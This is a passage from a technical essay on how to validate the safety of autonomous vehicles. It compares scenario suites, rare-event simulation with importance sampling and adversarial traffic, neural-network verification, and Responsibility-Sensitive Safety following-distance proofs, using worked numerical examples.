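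That agreement depends partly on three weak methods, which come last on both benchmarks in the same order. Among the five methods that score highest on NAVSIM, the correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive, which has the best collision score of all eight, drops from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly as heavily as running a red light (each multiplies the score by 0.7). Even perfect agreement with Bench2Drive would therefore not show that NAVSIM measures safety.

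*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a compromise that became NAVSIM's second version. Before the test, the method renders artificial views from many positions around where the human driver was four seconds after the real scene. The network plans from the real scene and then from the artificial views, and the views closest to where its first plan ended count most. This tests whether the network recovers from small errors, without running a simulator. Across 83 planners, scores from this method explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method.

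*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026) tested whether leading end-to-end models could make an ordinary turn. Four models succeeded in 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, the same four passed 9–68% of turns under a more relaxed rule, while replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. In most failures the car left the road or hit something beside it, and only about a tenth were caused by collisions with other vehicles.

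The two studies are compatible. Cao and colleagues tested planners ranging from simple constant-motion baselines to sophisticated ones, and gave them all perfect information about their surroundings. A score can separate good planners from bad ones over such a range without revealing that the leading models, which work from camera images and score within a few points of each other, cannot turn a corner. Open-loop scores may be more useful inside one company. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error was regularly related to closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across different designs.

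Gao and colleagues' results also undermine the assumption that a model that passes one test will pass similar ones. In one simulator, they started every turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, towards the side where the model was weaker, the model failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed. Commercial systems may be steadier than these research models, but anyone who uses equivalence classes or neighbourhoods for a learned driver has to demonstrate that steadiness first.

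### Errors in the suite itself

A suite also contains labeling errors. If annotators mislabel 1% of 10,000 pedestrians, a detector with 10 real misses may appear to have 110, and nobody can tell from the score whether a new version with 8 real misses is better. Missing labels do more harm, because if the annotators overlooked a woman in a dark coat, the test cannot record that the detector missed her too.

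Developers then tune their systems to the tests they know. Five of the models in Gao and colleagues' study have a "home" benchmark, on which their developers report results or train. These models passed 64% of the turns on their home benchmarks and 36% on the other two benchmarks. Some of them were never trained on the scenes in their home benchmark, but their developers may have chosen the version that scored best on it. A developer may also pick a benchmark that already suits the model, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

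Even an accurate, secret suite does not produce a failure rate without exposure weights, which are the frequencies at which each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose two cars each fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios, a pass rate of 99%. If the first car's failures are in scenarios that each occur once in a million miles, it will fail every 100,000 miles on average. If the second car's are in scenarios that each occur once in a billion miles, it will fail every 100 million. Wood and colleagues accept that simulation can support a statistical claim only if the scenarios are a representative sample, or if engineers can justify how much each one contributes to the total. A good suite should concentrate on difficult cases, so it will not be a representative sample.

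### How much is missing from the list

No weight can correct for a scenario that is absent, but statistics can estimate how much is absent. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, says:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events seen.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and records 500 hard-braking events, which engineers sort into 60 kinds. If 20 of these kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 20/500, or 4%. This is because any of the 500 events could have come last, and 20 of them would then have been of a new kind. With one event every 2,000 miles, a new kind should appear about every 50,000 miles.

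The two imaginary cars in the discussion of heavy tails each met about 100 difficult situations in 10 million miles, but their estimates differ. The first car could meet only 10 kinds of situation and will have met nearly all of them several times, so its estimate is close to zero. The second could meet 10,000 kinds, so about 99 of its 100 situations will have occurred only once, and its estimate is about 99%.

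The result depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they count a cut-in in rain and a cut-in at dusk as different kinds, more kinds will have been seen only once. Like the zero-failure formula, the estimate is valid only if events are independent and the mix of traffic stays the same. It does not measure how dangerous the next new kind will be.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

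The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor scrape. One of the side cameras captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the response, and estimated that a similar crash could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

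A pedestrian in the road, another driver's crash, a collision and a manoeuvre to the kerb could each have been on somebody's list of scenarios. The harm came from their sequence, and from a decision made after collision tests usually end. In all but one of Liu and colleagues' 14 competencies, the test stops as soon as a collision occurs or is no longer possible. Such a test could have included the thrown pedestrian and recorded a failure, but it would have ended before the car drove off.

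### Lists that grow

Defenders of scenario testing reply that engineers can keep adding to the list. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) distinguishes scenarios that experts derive from standards, accident data and specifications from those that engineers extract from recorded driving. A larger fleet supplies more recorded driving. Cars record hard braking and near misses as well as crashes, so engineers can find many new kinds of event before anyone is hurt. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's cars should meet a once-in-50-million-mile situation about four times a year.

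*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) combines human crash data, records from Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge, and argues that the resulting set of scenarios converges on a representative one for a given ODD. This is the strongest claim the approach can make. Outsiders could use the Good–Turing estimate to check how close the set is to convergence if Waymo published the total number of events and the number of kinds of event seen exactly once.

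The other reply is that engineers can reconstruct a crash that the tests failed to prevent and add it to the release tests, with variations in speed, angle and lighting. Every later version must then pass before release. This is valuable for learned components because retraining can bring back an old fault. But a list that grows this way depends on somebody meeting each new kind of event first, possibly in a crash. It also favours companies with large fleets. A newcomer can borrow scenarios from a shared database such as Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick helps to run, but many of them will be situations that were hard for another company's detector and not necessarily for its own.

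## The case for searching for rare failures in simulation

A list of test scenarios grows only when somebody thinks of a new danger or meets one on the road. Supporters of rare-event simulation want computers to generate the dangers instead. They build a model of traffic in which the other drivers behave much as people do, put the car's software into it and count the crashes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) aim to estimate the probability of an accident under a "base distribution" that represents ordinary traffic. Unlike a pass mark on a test suite, this probability is a failure rate, and estimating it doesn't require anyone to decide who was to blame for each crash.

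### What plain simulation costs

Suppose each simulated encounter, or run, ends in a crash with probability P. After N runs the engineers expect NP crashes, give or take √(NP). The relative error ε of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(NP), which gives

N ≈ 1 / (Pε²).

If P is one in a million and the engineers want a standard error of 10% of P, they need 100 million runs, of which only about 100 will end in a crash. To be 95% confident that their estimate is within 10% of P, they need 384 million. At 20 seconds a run, a thousand computers simulating in real time would take 23 days to complete 100 million runs, and the engineers would have to repeat them for every new version of the software.

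### Drawing hard cases on purpose

Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The engineers draw difficult situations more often than they occur in traffic and correct for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x, q(x) the probability with which the engineers draw it, and c(x) the chance that it ends in a crash. Then

P = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, with each crash weighted by p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives nonzero probability to every situation in which the car could crash.

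Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, with a tiny gap followed by hard braking. The car crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins and in no other cut-ins, so P is one in a million. The engineers choose q so that half of their runs are severe, which gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs they see about 100 crashes, so their estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The error is 10%, the same as with 100 million plain runs, which is 5,000 times as many.

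Now suppose the car also has a weakness that nobody suspects. One cut-in in 100,000 happens in thick spray with an ordinary gap, and the car crashes in 40% of those. The true crash probability is then five in a million. The half of the runs that are not severe still follow the natural proportions, so 20,000 runs will contain on average 0.1 cut-ins in spray and 0.04 crashes from them. If the engineers run the test once, they have about a 96% chance of seeing no such crash, and they will then report one in a million, plus or minus 10%, which is a fifth of the true value. Otherwise they will most likely see one crash with a weight of 2, and their estimate will be about twenty times too high. The estimate is correct only on average, over many repetitions of the test.

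*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this can happen without any warning in the data. In its example, a car fails when a random disturbance is either very large or very small, but the tester's q covers only the large values. The estimate converges to the probability of the large values alone, and the error calculated from the runs looks acceptable. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a best guess. The guarantee requires that a car that crashes in one case also crashes in every harsher one. End-to-end models that pass a turn from one starting position and fail it from another nearby may well not meet this condition.

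### Learning where to look

The best possible q would draw only situations that end in a crash, in proportion to how often they occur. Every crash would then have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the answer, but engineers would need to know P already to construct this q. The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. O'Kelly and colleagues used the method on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California, with five other cars around the one under test. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision. Their most detailed trial had 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. In each round, the program shifted q to make runs like the most dangerous 1% more likely. The estimate then came from a fresh batch of runs drawn from the best q found.

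The learned q boxed the car in and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster, which produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. That gain is modest for a search that used 500,000 runs, although the same settings later worked for a second, camera-based car with far fewer runs. O'Kelly and colleagues also checked the method against 1.3 million plain runs, more than most studies can carry out. The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain-simulation estimate at three of the four danger thresholds, and at one of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The difference could be due to chance or to q missing some of the dangerous cases.

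Many search methods do not estimate a failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a program that controls the disturbances around the car, such as a pedestrian's change of pace or sensor noise. The program receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. The probability of a sequence of disturbances is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty can be applied step by step.

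The result is a plausible crash that engineers can study and fix, but it may account for little of the total risk. If the most likely failure occurs once in 10 million miles and a thousand others each occur once in a billion miles, the others together cause ten times as many crashes. Such programs also tend to find the same failures repeatedly. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, note that reinforcement learning over-exploits known failures and covers the rest poorly. A search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

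Hazard-boundary search maps where failures begin. At the crossing at dusk, the car can detect the woman about 1.2 seconds late and still avoid hitting her if she is 40 metres away, but only half a second late if she is 30 metres away. The boundary is the line through all such points, though real traffic involves many more than two variables. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searches for it by evolving traffic scenarios and a learned component's outputs together and keeping combinations close to the line between safe and unsafe. The method outperformed a standard genetic algorithm in a driving case study. Sharifi treats the boundary as probabilistic because a neural network can produce very different outputs from similar inputs. Engineers can use such a map to see which detection errors matter and to help design a monitor for them, but to turn it into a crash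 rate they need to know how often each combination occurs.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model after each batch of runs to predict where the system will fail. The model takes little compute, and they use it both to choose the next runs and to estimate the failure probability.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

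Weighting runs is harder in driving than in the cut-in example because a run consists of hundreds of time steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios p/q at every step. If the tester alters the traffic at 300 steps and each ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 2 in 10 million. Small differences between runs produce very large differences in weight, so a handful of runs determine the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer write that existing methods do not scale to such long sequences, and they propose a q that adapts to the state of the traffic (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

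The best-known solution comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Other cars follow natural behaviour learned from recordings, except at critical moments, when one selected car may make a hostile move with a probability set by a neural network. At every other step the ratio is exactly 1, so the weights stay manageable.

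Training that network was hard because almost every step of ordinary driving contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uncritical steps from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is what "dense" refers to. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on the full data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes. To estimate crash rates, they rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate rather than for causing as many crashes as possible. The usual practice of training on the network's own latest behaviour led them to underestimate the crash rate, so they collected the training data with a fixed behaviour instead.

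On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 300, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. To reach a margin of error of 30%, Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic gave a similar speed-up on a second driving model without retraining.

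They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on two tracks in Michigan. The car drove on an otherwise empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one, Mcity. They calculated that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. The tests varied only the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather or light.

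Liu and colleagues use a related method for the simulated laps in their 2026 assessment. To decide which car should make an adversarial manoeuvre, and when, they multiply the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. They don't know that chance for the car under test, so they estimate it with a model of a human driver. This is sensible when the car fails in the same situations as people, but a learned system may also fail in situations that people find easy, and the method will not concentrate its runs there. It can still find unexpected failures. For example, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

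### Generating failures with diffusion models

Researchers have also generated failures with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles its training examples, in this case crashes. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares more than 1,000 generated failures in each of several scenarios with those from plain simulation. The cross-entropy method generated no failures in one scenario, and in another it produced too few failures of two kinds and too many of a rare kind. The diffusion model covered the range of failures much better, although it missed a few very rare crashes.

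The early versions were slow. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes smaller, faster models that generate dangerous sensor errors while the car is driving, so that its planner can allow for them. At a simulated junction with one other vehicle, this planner failed less often and caused fewer delays than a simple baseline controller.

These models address the most dangerous problem in importance sampling, which is missing a failure region. However, engineers cannot estimate how often crashes happen from a thousand realistic crashes alone. They also need the weight of each crash, and calculating it requires p(x).

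### Three ways a simulator can be wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their estimates are only as accurate as the simulator. More runs reduce the sampling error but not errors in the simulated world, so the published margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues name sensor data and the behaviour of other road users as two sources of the gap between simulation and reality. The assumed frequency of events is a third.

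Many studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, avoid the sensor problem by bypassing perception, so their estimates leave out crashes caused by missed detections. O'Kelly and colleagues fed rendered images to their camera-based car, which made each run about 15 times slower. Rendering can also make the estimated failure rate too low, if clean images make detection too easy, or too high, if artificial textures cause misses that would never happen on a street.

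Learned world simulators may generate better images. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data in real time (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive worlds. A spokeswoman told TTNews that it lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". That is its main attraction for rare-event testing, but images of these situations are hard to check because there are no recordings to compare them with. Such a simulator is itself a learned component and may be least accurate where it had the least training data. Even in the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, which were built from real recordings, up to 12% of the replayed human turns failed the test.

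The behaviour of other road users is easier to compare with reality. Liu and colleagues built a simulator in which each driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. They repeatedly adjusted the chances of such errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the official records. The simulator then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of data from Michigan. This is a much closer match than most simulators have shown. But a model tuned to crash records should reproduce them, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The comparison also covers only human drivers among other human drivers, and O'Kelly and colleagues point out that recordings of human traffic do not show how drivers respond to an automated car.

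Two results from Mcity suggest that such choices can greatly change the estimated crash rate. The 21 million natural tests in the *Nature* paper imply about one crash in 700,000 drives. Three years later, several of the same researchers estimated one crash every 330 miles for a newer version of Autoware in simulated traffic at the same site. Even if each of the earlier drives covered only a couple of hundred metres, the rates differ more than a hundredfold. The software, the route and the traffic model had all changed, so the figures do not show which change caused the difference, or that either estimate is wrong. But they do show that a simulated crash rate is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic used in the simulation.

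The frequency of rare events is the hardest input to check. If a certain kind of cut-in never occurs among the 11,701 that Liu and colleagues used, the zero-failure formula shows only that it is probably rarer than one in 3,900. Any more precise estimate, such as one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million, depends on the curve that the engineers fit to the rest of the data. That cut-in's contribution to the estimated crash rate is proportional to its frequency, so if the frequency is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the contribution is too. This uncertainty matters much less when searching for failures. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the search can find dangerous situations even when the base distribution is wrong, and this seems right, because a crash is worth fixing whatever its exact frequency.

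### Replaying fatal crashes

Reconstruction avoids some of these problems by starting from real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues rebuilt in simulation the fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in the part of Arizona where Waymo then operated. There were 72, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021). In each simulation, they replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. If a crash involved two vehicles, they ran it twice, once with the software as the driver who started the conflict (the initiator) and once as the driver who had to respond.

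The software prevented every crash as the initiator, without urgent evasive manoeuvres, and 82% as the responder, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo adds that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck its car from behind. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start many of the conflicts that kill people, so the initiator result is less surprising than it looks. The responder's role is a better test of skill. Waymo later compared the software in that role with a model of an attentive human driver, who might also have avoided some of these crashes.

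The set covers all the fatal crashes in one area over ten years, so the frequencies come from the real world and not from a fitted curve. However, it includes only crashes that human drivers had. The fatal crash rate of an automated fleet is

human rate × share of human crashes that remain + rate of new crashes that only the automated car would cause.

Reconstruction estimates the first part and gives no information about the second, which would include crashes like the one in which the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. The reconstructions also come from the company that built the software. Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction of any type both in the reconstructions and in Waymo's later road record.

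### When to believe a simulated rate

Engineers can check each of the weak points separately. To test q, they can choose a milder event, such as hard braking, that is common enough for plain simulation, and compare the rate estimated using q with the rate from plain simulation. A second search using a different method may also find a region that the first one missed. To test the sensors, they can recreate recorded streets in the simulator and check that the detector misses the same pedestrians in the recording and the simulation, since it could miss different ones and still have similar average scores.

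The most convincing test of the whole simulator would be to predict a fleet's crash rates in a new city before it starts driving there. The operator could publish the simulated rate of each type of crash, using no crash data from that city, and compare it with the actual rate a year later. Waymo's fleet is now large enough for such a test. Its roughly 183 injury crashes determine the injury rate to within about 15%, so a simulator that was wrong by a factor of two would clearly fail. Its three serious crashes are compatible with any predicted count between 0.6 and 8.8, so only a very bad simulator would fail on those. Even a simulator that predicted injuries well would be extrapolating when it predicted deaths.

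Comparing two versions of the software in the same simulator requires less realism than estimating the crash rate of either one. If the simulated drivers are a little too aggressive, both versions will crash too often, but the ratio of their crash rates may still be about right. The errors will not cancel if the new version has a weakness that the simulator cannot reproduce. For example, a simulator that supplies every pedestrian's true position will not show that the new version is poor at detecting people in dark coats.

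## The case for mathematical proof

Each simulated encounter checks a single case, so a learned component may still fail in the cases between those tested, however many are run. Supporters of formal verification want to rule out some failures altogether by describing a set of inputs mathematically and proving that none of them produces a bad output. Such a proof has no sampling error and does not depend on how often each input occurs on the road, because the failure rate over the set is zero.

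For a neural network f, the statement to prove has the form

for every input x in the region D, the output f(x) has the property P.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a common version. D contains every image close to one known image, for instance every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and P requires the network to give all of them the same label. Any image in D that gets a different label is a counterexample to the statement. A verifier is a program that looks for proofs. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement.

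### Two neurons by hand

Many image networks are built from ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes one input x, a change in brightness between −1 and 1, and outputs y, the resulting shift in the steering angle in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The requirement is that the shift never exceeds 1.5 degrees.

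The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, since the actual maximum is 1. The method adds the largest h₁, at x = 1, to the largest h₂, at x = −1, although no single input produces both.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

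A better method bounds h₁ and h₂ with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the requirement without splitting. In larger networks the lines also leave some slack, which builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers still have to split.

Splitting may double the number of cases for each neuron whose input could be positive or negative, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

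### From days to seconds

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier, in 2017. It treats the network as a system of linear equations with extra conditions for the ReLU neurons. It splits a neuron into cases only when it cannot satisfy those conditions otherwise. They tried it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

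Most leading verifiers now combine line-based bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. If that bound doesn't meet the requirement, the verifier splits the region, or one neuron, into two cases and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once. The best-known program of this kind, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and includes the conditions from each split in the calculation.

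It won the latest annual contest between verifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concerned very small text classifiers, and without them it solved 91%. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and most problems had a time limit between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108 problems.

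The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and on the problems closest to driving. The cruise control problems come from a secondary track.

| Task of the network | Problems | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Detecting an object in a 52 × 52 pixel image | 72 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
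| Judging the distance of a car in a generated image | 21 | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 45 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 100 seconds | 34 | 16 | 0 |

Verification has improved since Reluplex, but a high share of solved problems does not mean the networks are safe, because a counterexample also counts as a solution. For the traffic signs, the verifier mostly found small changes to the image that altered the network's answer. The object detector did much better, but its developers had deliberately made it small.

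Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One benchmark uses networks that Kaulen trained for provable robustness, some of them on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. One of these networks labels 84% of the photographs correctly, and for 66% there is also a proof that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range alters the correct answer. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, reaches only 57% and 35%. A car maker would have to weigh that loss of accuracy against the value of the proofs.

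### Proving that a car can steer in fog

Small changes to individual pixels have little to do with weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to prove something closer to driving. They trained four small end-to-end networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph, two for a highway and two for an arterial road. On each road, one network learned only from clear weather and the other also from fog, night and low sun. At points along the route they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, for example, and blended the two:

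x(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1.

A single number, s, describes the disturbance in place of thousands of pixel values, so line-based bounds can cover every value of s. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces to tighten the bounds. A network passed if its average steering shift along the route could not exceed 0.84 degrees, even if s changed in the worst possible way from point to point. A shift of that size, held for 1.85 seconds, would move the car the 0.67 metres to the edge of its lane.

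Excluding clear weather, where the result is trivial, the proofs agreed with simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases. Every network that passed the proof for a condition also stayed in its lane, although one used the entire 0.67 metres. In the other two cases, the network failed the proof but drove acceptably. The proof allowed fog or darkness to vary along the road, whereas it stayed constant during each drive.

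The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at which highway laps left the lane, and six of the ten agreements come from that highway. In one of the other four, the calculation may have predicted the failure for the wrong reason. For the arterial network trained only in clear weather, the calculated shift peaked just above the limit at 41% fog, which Ghalan and colleagues present as a failure hidden between test cases. But the simulated car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated shift was only 69% of the limit. The peak does not explain that failure, and nobody has yet driven the car in 41% fog. The bound on the network's steering is proven, but the step from average steering shift to leaving the lane is an approximation.

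### A following distance with a proof

Other researchers prove properties of driving rules, which are much simpler than neural networks. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). Its formulas express five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility".

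For the first rule, suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, and then it brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. It needs a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car can brake. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance and the last is the front car's.

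Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10 + 0.25 metres before braking, by which time it is travelling at 21 m/s and needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

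A proof by induction shows that this is enough for a whole journey. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of the minimum gap guarantees that it cannot hit the car in front during that time. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to each later dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule for cars in the same lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

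The full model adds lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. It guarantees that a car that follows the rules will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed them. A car that follows the rules can still be in a crash that someone else causes. If it is boxed in on a motorway, it cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, and keeping its distance from the car ahead does not stop other drivers from hitting it from behind, as often happens to Waymo's cars.

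Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the model's logic in terms of assumptions and guarantees. One assumption is that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car needs a gap of 65.4 metres, and if the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², it will still be doing about 50 km/h when it reaches the wreck. Engineers could require 65.4 metres at all times, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

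### What the proof needs from perception

The formula also assumes accurate measurements of the gap and both speeds. If the car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is actually 19 m/s, the correct minimum gap is 42.8 metres and the car is following 2.4 metres too closely. If the sensors don't detect the front car, the car cannot apply the rule to it.

According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), a perception contract assumes a limit on the vision system's error that is tight enough to prove the whole control loop safe. For example, a contract might assume that the measured gap is never more than 2 metres too long and the front car's measured speed is never more than 1 m/s too high. If both cars' measured speeds are 20 m/s, the planner can then make the proof valid again by keeping a measured gap of 44.8 metres.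 *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land using cameras.

The review *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) found that safety guarantees for systems like these usually include explicit assumptions about the physical model but little about perception and sensing. For a car with learned perception, the assumptions about perception and sensing are the most likely to fail. No detector can satisfy a contract with certainty, so engineers still need to know how often it violates the contract.

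Proofs about learned planners often avoid the problem by giving the network exact positions and speeds. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that such controllers usually have only a few layers, which makes them relatively easy to verify. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car in a single lane with another car ahead or behind. They first proved which accelerations are safe in every situation, for a journey of any length and with reaction times and braking that vary within limits. They then checked whether two neural networks, trained by trial and error in a simulator, ever chose any other acceleration.

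Both networks did, and the check produced numerous counterexamples. Prebet and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulator, which did not match the written specification of how the cars should move. Sampled tests in the same simulator could have missed this mismatch, because it would have been present in both training and testing.

### Guarantees with a percentage

Statistical guarantees are weaker than proof. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, the error rate is below some limit with high confidence. The zero-failure formula is the simplest example. If n independent test cases produce no errors, the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. If engineers use the same data to choose among K networks, the limit rises to ln(K/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, choosing among 1,000 candidates takes 3.3 times as much data as testing one for the same limit. Shalev-Shwartz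 and colleagues propose a PAC model for sensing that measures errors by their effect on the car's plan, and they rely on redundant sensors to keep the data requirement manageable.

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around each prediction. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers have recorded how far off it was in 999 earlier cases. They take the 950th smallest error, say 0.8 metres, and draw a circle of that radius around the next predicted position. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the circle contains the pedestrian with at least 95% probability. The argument works for any network, but a badly trained one will have large circles.

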